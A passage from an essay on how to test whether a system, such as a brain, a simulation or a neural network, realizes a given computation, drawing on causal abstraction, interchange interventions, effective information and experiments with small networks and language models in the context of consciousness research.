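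A perfect simulation therefore realizes the brain's computation in the sense relevant to consciousness only if complete rounds are the grain that counts and the route through the processor doesn't matter. Integrated information theory has a rule for choosing the grain, but it rests on the theory's claims about experience. Kanai and Ma have not yet adopted a rule, Wiese relies on a similarity to living organisms, and a biological naturalist holds that no description that leaves out life could be enough. Knowing everything about the program and the hardware would not be enough to determine which of them is right.

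## How intrinsic realization can be tested

People who disagree about which computations matter for consciousness can still test whether a system realizes a particular one. A test has four steps:

1. State in advance which variables the computation uses and which parts of the system hold them.
2. Intervene on one of those parts and compare the result with what the computation predicts.
3. Repeat this in cases unlike the ones that suggested the hypothesis.
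4. Rename the system's states and parts, and check that the conclusion stays the same.

The first step is needed because someone who chooses the parts after seeing the results can make almost any computation fit, as Putnam did with his rock. The Cogitate Consortium took a similar precaution by having supporters of both theories commit to predictions before the experiment.

Researchers have worked out the details of such tests mainly on artificial neural networks, where they can record and overwrite the activity of every unit. Geiger, Harding and Icard observe in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) that neuroscientists are far from having such access to a brain.

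### Swapping one stored value for another

Suppose a network has learned to add three numbers, and you think it adds the first two, stores the result, and then adds the third. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) uses such a network to explain the *interchange intervention*, in which an experimenter replaces the activity of one part of a network with the activity that part had on a different input.

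An experimenter first runs the network on 4 + 5 + 6 and records the activity of the part thought to hold the first sum. That activity should stand for 9. The experimenter then runs the network on 1 + 2 + 3, where the same part should stand for 3, and overwrites that part with the recorded activity before the network finishes. If the part does hold the first sum, the output will be 9 + 3 = 12.

An output of 12 would not be conclusive, because the network might have added a different pair first, and with these numbers every pair gives the same prediction. A recording from 4 + 7 + 5 gives a different prediction for each pair.

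| What the part holds | Output after a swap from 4 + 5 + 6 | Output after a swap from 4 + 7 + 5 |
|---|---|---|
| First + second | 9 + 3 = 12 | 11 + 3 = 14 |
| Second + third | 1 + 11 = 12 | 1 + 12 = 13 |
| First + third | 10 + 2 = 12 | 9 + 2 = 11 |
| All three | 15 | 16 |
| Nothing the network uses | 6 | 6 |

*Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) compares hypotheses like these, layer by layer, in a version of the early language model GPT-2 that had learned to add three numbers between 1 and 10.

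The last row of the table shows why interventions are needed. A decoder might read the first sum from a part that the rest of the network ignores, but swapping the activity of that part would leave the output at 6. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) gives a small example in which an intervention changes the network's answer. The network answers "true" when its output is above 0. On one input, its output is −1.2 and one of its units has the value −0.34. Setting that unit to 1.34 raises the output to 0.48, so the answer changes from "false" to "true", as the hypothesized computation predicts.

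Interchange interventions also help with a problem in Kanai and Ma's account, which counts only "admissible" interventions but does not specify which interventions are admissible. In a swap, the experimenter inserts only activity that the part produces on some ordinary input. But if the hypothesis is wrong, the rest of the network may receive a combination of activity that never occurs in normal operation, and its response may be hard to interpret.

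The last step of the test is to suppose that the network uses a code in which more activity stands for a smaller sum. The hypothesis still holds, because its requirements don't depend on what anyone calls the states. It requires that 1 + 2 and 2 + 1 leave the part in states with the same later effects, that 4 + 5 leaves it in a state with different later effects, and that the first two numbers affect the output only through this part.

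Researchers usually make thousands of swaps and report the *interchange intervention accuracy*, the share of swaps after which the network gives the answer that the computation predicts. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) uses this share to measure how closely a computation fits a network. A network that scores 98% can be described as carrying out the simple computation with occasional mistakes, or as carrying out a more complicated computation that includes the exceptions. Geiger and colleagues note that the simple description may explain more, for instance if a larger system treats the exceptions as errors and corrects them. A theory of experience probably needs the more complicated description, as the example of migraine suggested.

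### Variables spread over several units

Several units can hold a variable together. In an example from Geiger and colleagues, a child sees two shapes and two faces and has to say whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both match or both differ. One algorithm checks the shapes, then the faces, and then compares the two results. A simple network can do the first check with two units. If numbers *x* and *y* stand for the shapes, one unit takes the value *x* − *y* when that is positive and 0 otherwise, and the other does the same with *y* − *x*. Both units are at 0 when the shapes match, and one is above 0 when they differ. The two units together therefore encode whether the shapes match, and an experimenter who wants to change that variable has to control both.

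Networks that learn a task by themselves usually mix their variables further. Suppose one unit has the value 5 and another has the value 1. The network might use half their sum, 3, as one variable and half their difference, 2, as another. To change the first variable from 3 to 9 without affecting the second, you would have to change both units, to 11 and 7. Each new variable is a weighted sum of the old ones, so the translation is *linear*. Geiger and colleagues report that in a network trained on the matching task, researchers could not find the algorithm in any set of units, but found it after a linear translation.

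They call the general relation *causal abstraction*. Let *L* be the system, *H* the computation, and *i* an intervention on the system. One rule, *τ*, translates the system's states into the computation's states, and another, *ω*, translates interventions. The computation fits if

*τ*(Run(*L* after *i*)) = Run(*H* after *ω*(*i*))

for every intervention that the rules cover. In the adding network, the left side means making the swap, letting the network finish, and translating its output, which gives 12. The right side means setting the first sum to 9 in the algorithm and finishing the addition on paper, which also gives 12. This resembles the equation by which Kanai and Ma compare a brain with a computer, but their translation is one-to-one. Here, many states of the system can count as the same state of the computation, so one can ignore detail that makes no difference.

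### Choosing the grain by effective information

Someone still has to decide how much detail to ignore. Ma and Kanai suggest that the system's own behavior can determine this, and one of the measures they mention is *effective information*, from a 2017 paper by Erik Hoel. If you set a system to each of its states equally often, effective information is how much you can learn, on average, about the state you set by looking at the state that follows.

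Suppose a system has four states. From any of the first three, it moves at random to one of those three, each with probability 1/3. From the fourth, it stays where it is. If you set the system to each of its four states equally often, each state is equally likely to come next, so your uncertainty about the next state is 2 bits. Once you know which state was set, the uncertainty is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, for each of the first three and 0 for the fourth, which averages about 1.19 bits. Effective information is the difference, 2 − 1.19, or about 0.81 bits.

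Merging the first three states into one gives a two-state system that always stays in its current state. If you set each state equally often, you can tell from the next state which one you set, so effective information is 1 bit. By this measure, the coarser description is better, because the differences among the first three states have no lasting effect. Renaming the states doesn't change the effective information of either description.

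The weakness is that the meaning of "equally often" depends on the description. It means setting the fourth state a quarter of the time in the full description, but half the time in the merged one. The table compares the two descriptions under the same interventions, with the first three states sharing the remaining time equally.

| How often one sets the fourth state | Full description | Merged description |
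|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the time | 0.81 bits | 0.81 bits |
| Half of the time | 1 bit | 1 bit |

The whole advantage of merging states came from the change in interventions. This holds in general, because merging states under the same interventions can discard information but cannot add any.

A defender could answer that treating all states at a given grain alike is the fairest way to measure what those states do, because it doesn't depend on how often the surroundings produce them. But the result then depends on the list of states one starts with. Suppose a better microscope reveals that the fourth state is really three states, which also change at random among themselves. The full description now has six states and an effective information of 1 bit, so merging states doesn't increase it. The measure can rank descriptions once someone has settled the list of states and the range of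 interventions, and Ma and Kanai make their claim only on that condition. A defender also still has to explain why the most informative grain should be the one that matters for experience.

### A mapping for every algorithm

In the adding network example, we assumed we knew where to look. In practice, researchers often use a computer to find the right translation, or *mapping*, by adjusting the mapping until swaps have the effects the algorithm predicts. This search can succeed too easily if the mapping can take any form.

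In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that with unrestricted mappings, any network that does a task correctly can be mapped to any algorithm for that task. The proof requires conditions that they consider realistic. The possible inputs must be countable, as strings of text are. In every layer, different inputs must produce different activity, and each output must have some possible activity that leads to it. The network must also have room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.

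The conditions show why a match is so easy to obtain. If every input produces its own pattern of activity, a flexible enough mapping can recover the entire input from the pattern and calculate any variable the algorithm requires. Since some pattern leads to each output, the mapping can then supply one that produces the required answer. The mapping does the computing, as the person counting the 1s did when a notebook seemed to track odd and even.

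Sutter and colleagues trained a network with three layers of 16 units on the matching task, using lists of four numbers in place of shapes and faces. The network answered correctly more than 99% of the time. With linear mappings, they could find the algorithm's two comparisons in the earlier layers but much less well in the third, which seems to show where the network makes them. With non-linear mappings, the algorithm fitted almost perfectly in every layer. They then tested untrained networks with random connection strengths. With the most flexible mapping, more than 80% of swaps still had the predicted effect, compared with 50% for guessing.

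The results were more extreme for Pythia, a family of language models. Given "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", a model should continue with "Juana". The algorithm being tested finds which of the two names is repeated, then chooses the other. Using non-linear mappings, Sutter and colleagues matched this algorithm to untrained models with 100% accuracy, although those models cannot do the task. They also matched it to the two smallest models after training, which never learned the task either.

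These experiments go further than the proof, which applies only to networks that do the task. But they fall short of it for one of the matching-task algorithms, which merely copies the first item and then works out the answer in a single step. Even non-linear mappings were only about 50% accurate for this algorithm. When the researchers trained the mapping on just 1,000 examples, it reached more than 99% accuracy on those same examples, which suggests that it had memorized them. A perfect mapping may exist even if no one can find one that works on new cases.

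Testing on new cases also showed that the match with the untrained language models was spurious. In the main experiment, the sentences in the final test were new but the names were not. When the researchers trained the mapping on one set of names and tested it on another, they could no longer match the algorithm to an untrained model. In the trained model, the non-linear mapping still fitted perfectly, and a linear one fitted fairly well. The third step of the test therefore ruled out a match that the second could not, but only when the names were new as well as the sentences.

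### Which mappings to allow

Geiger and colleagues accept that every large enough network implements every algorithm for its task if mappings are unrestricted. They think this is tolerable because an algorithm that a network implements may not be a good explanation of what the network does. A good explanation should predict how the network will behave in new situations. Which mappings are suitable may depend on what one wants to explain.

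That answer is reasonable for explaining behavior, but whether a brain is conscious can't vary with what researchers want to explain. A theory that ties consciousness to a computation therefore needs a restriction based on the system itself.

One such restriction, which follows from the meaning of "intervention", is that an intervention may only set values and must leave the rest of the mechanism unchanged. A circuit could work out the answer to the matching task in one step from all four items, and also record whether the shapes match in a part that affects nothing else. From this record and the answer, you can infer whether the faces match. If the shapes match and the answer is "yes", for example, the faces must match too. Geiger and colleagues show that one can translate this circuit into the algorithm that checks each pair separately. But to "change" whether the shapes match, an experimenter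 would have to rewire the part that produces the answer so that it responded only to the faces, which would make it a different circuit. Under this restriction, then, the original circuit doesn't realize the algorithm. The restriction doesn't exclude the mappings in the Pythia experiments, however, because the interventions there only set values.

Many researchers allow only linear mappings. The physical reason is that a typical artificial unit responds to a weighted sum of its inputs, so the next layer can use a linear variable directly. Neuroscientists give a similar reason for using linear decoders. But the rule can exclude variables that a network actually uses. Geiger and colleagues describe small recurrent networks that learned to repeat a series of symbols. The networks stored each symbol in the direction of an activity pattern and its position in the series in the pattern's size.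 A linear mapping would miss this code, although the networks relied on it. The rule can also be too weak. Sutter and colleagues found that linear mappings sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task itself, so part of the success must have come from the mapping.

A more principled requirement would be that the rest of the system respond to the distinctions the mapping draws. A network's stored sum would then count if later layers respond to it, just as the relay's position counts because the lamp responds to it. Nobody has turned this requirement into a general rule for choosing mappings, but new cases provide evidence about it. Geiger and colleagues argue that if an algorithm uses states that are "native" to the system, it should continue to predict the system's behavior on unfamiliar inputs. They cite work on models that judge whether a price lies between two numbers. In that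 work, variables located with linear mappings helped researchers predict how the models would do on variants of the task, such as prices in a different currency.

Success on new cases is evidence that a computation belongs to a system, but does not make it so. A network trained only on dollars could realize a computation even if it failed with lira. Researchers can gather further evidence by fitting the same kind of mapping to an untrained network. If the score is just as high there, the trained network's score is not evidence of what that network does.

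### When several algorithms pass

Restricting the mappings doesn't guarantee a single answer. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. There are several ways to compute this. One is to check that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true. Another is to check separately for "only the first" and "only the second".

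The network was small enough for the researchers to examine every group of units. They tested two candidate algorithms, and each passed with 100% accuracy in several different places in the network. They then started from the network instead, looking for parts that could produce the right answers without the rest. Many could, and for any one of these parts they found several consistent accounts of what its units were computing.

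"Exclusive or" has only four possible inputs, so few swaps could distinguish two algorithms. A brain responds to far more situations, so more swaps could distinguish them, but it also has far more places where one of the algorithms might fit by chance. Nobody knows which effect would be larger.

Méloux and colleagues suggest that a unique explanation might not be necessary if several let researchers predict and control what a network does. Alternatively, one could require an explanation to meet several criteria at once. One device can realize two computations without contradiction, as Chalmers accepted. But this is a problem for testing theories of consciousness if one theory ties an experience to the first computation and a rival ties it to the second. If a brain passes the test for both, the result doesn't favor either theory. And if a computation fits two parts of the brain equally well,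 researchers can't use the test to tell which part is the correlate.

### Measuring computations in a brain

Gamez (2014), in *Can we prove that there are computational correlates of consciousness*, points out that testing whether computations correlate with consciousness requires a plausible way of measuring which computations a brain carries out. He considers Chalmers's account of implementation as a possible method and argues that it fails even for a desktop computer. If the method can't identify a program that people already know the computer is running, it is unlikely to identify unknown computations in a brain.

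Gamez allowed that another account of implementation might do better. Causal abstraction is a candidate, since it lets a variable be spread over many units instead of requiring a separate region for each variable. But this flexibility also makes its unrestricted version trivial. Sutter and colleagues had access to every unit of their networks and still could not tell from the score alone whether a network implemented an algorithm. Neuroscientists with perfect recordings of a brain would have the same problem.

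Researchers' recordings of the brain are far from perfect. To make an interchange intervention on a brain, they would have to record a pattern across a population of cells while a person sees one picture, then reproduce it in the same cells while the person sees another. fMRI does not record single cells. Electrodes inside the skull are more precise but cover the brain unevenly, as they did in the Cogitate study. Ma and Kanai name magnetic pulses and optogenetics among the ways to intervene, but a magnetic pulse is too coarse to produce a chosen pattern in chosen cells, and researchers have used optogenetics mainly in animals.

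Cruder tests are possible. To test Mathis and Mozer's persistence theory, an experimenter could send a magnetic pulse to the relevant area shortly after a word appears, to cut the module's output short, and predict that people will fail to see the word. As a control, the pulse could come later, after the output has lasted long enough. If people saw the word in both cases, this would count against the theory, provided recordings confirmed that the early pulse had ended the output. If they missed the word only after an early pulse, this would support the theory. But the pulse would have changed both what the cells did and what they computed, so the result would not show which of the two mattered.

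### Separating the cells from the computation

To tell a computational correlate from a neural one, researchers would need a *double dissociation*, a pair of experiments in which one changes the computational correlate but not the neural one, and the other does the reverse.

| Experiment | If experience goes with the computation | If experience goes with the particular cells |
|---|---|---|
| Change the cells and keep the computation | It stays the same | It changes or disappears |
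| Keep the cells and change the computation | It changes or disappears | It stays the same |

Recovery from some brain injuries is a partial version of the first experiment, because other neurons take over the function of the damaged ones. If a patient regained a kind of experience when these neurons began to carry out the old computation, and not before, the original neurons would not have been necessary for it. This would count against a correlate that consisted of particular cells. But since the replacements are also neurons, with the same chemistry, it would leave open whether experience requires neurons of some kind.

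To answer that, one would have to replace the cells with something else, such as a chip. Gamez argues in *From Correlates to Theories of Consciousness* that this experiment would destroy the means of measuring its outcome. Scientists measure consciousness through reports, which they trust because they assume that adults with normally functioning brains are conscious and can describe their experience. That assumption does not cover a patient with a chip in the brain. The patient would make the same reports as before, but nobody would know whether to treat them as measurements. Researchers could extend the assumption to such patients, but they would then be assuming part of what the experiment was meant to test.

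The same reasoning applies to many other candidates. Gamez explains that showing a pattern of firing is sufficient for an experience, without any contribution from the blood, would require observing the pattern with and without blood, and blood with and without the pattern. Some of these combinations never occur in a normal brain. He concludes that it will be difficult or impossible to identify every part of a correlate through experiments that leave the brain normal.

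The second experiment has a different problem, because any change in a brain's computation is also a physical change in the brain. An experimenter can keep only some description of the neural activity constant. With optogenetics, for example, they might make the same cells in an animal fire the same number of times, in either a steady pattern or a scrambled one. If only the steady pattern made the animal behave as though it saw a picture, the number of spikes would not be the correlate. But someone who favors neural correlates could answer that the correlate was the steady pattern all along. The experiment is informative only if both sides say beforehand which features of the activity they think matter.

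The clamp from the replay study would keep the neurons' firing exactly the same while removing its dependence on the input. The areas that produce speech and movement would then receive the same signals as before, so the person would report the same experience. Replacing the cells while keeping the whole computation also leaves the reports unchanged. Researchers can therefore learn less about experience from an experiment the more completely it separates the cells from the computation.

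Researchers therefore have to rely on partly separating a computation from the cells that perform it, in people whose reports they trust. If an experience always followed the computation from one set of cells to another and vanished whenever the computation was disrupted, this would be strong evidence that the computation is a correlate in humans. But the computation could still be a prerequisite for the experience, or something people need in order to notice and report it, since disrupting either would also change what they say.

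Passing the intervention test establishes even less about experience. The network that adds three numbers can pass it, and so can a thermostat if the hypothesis is about heating. A simulated brain might pass too, because swapping two of its stored voltages could have the effects we would expect from the brain's computation. It would pass whether the voltages affected one another directly or through a central processor, so the result could not settle whether Wiese is right to require direct causal flow. Passing the test shows that a system realizes a computation at a certain grain. The claim that consciousness consists in that computation has to come from a theory, and passing is also compatible with theories that deny the claim.

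Failing the test can have more definite consequences when a theory makes the computation necessary for consciousness, but only if the experimenters looked for the computation in the right form. For example, experimenters who used only linear mappings on the networks that stored position in the size of a pattern would have wrongly concluded that those networks did not store position.
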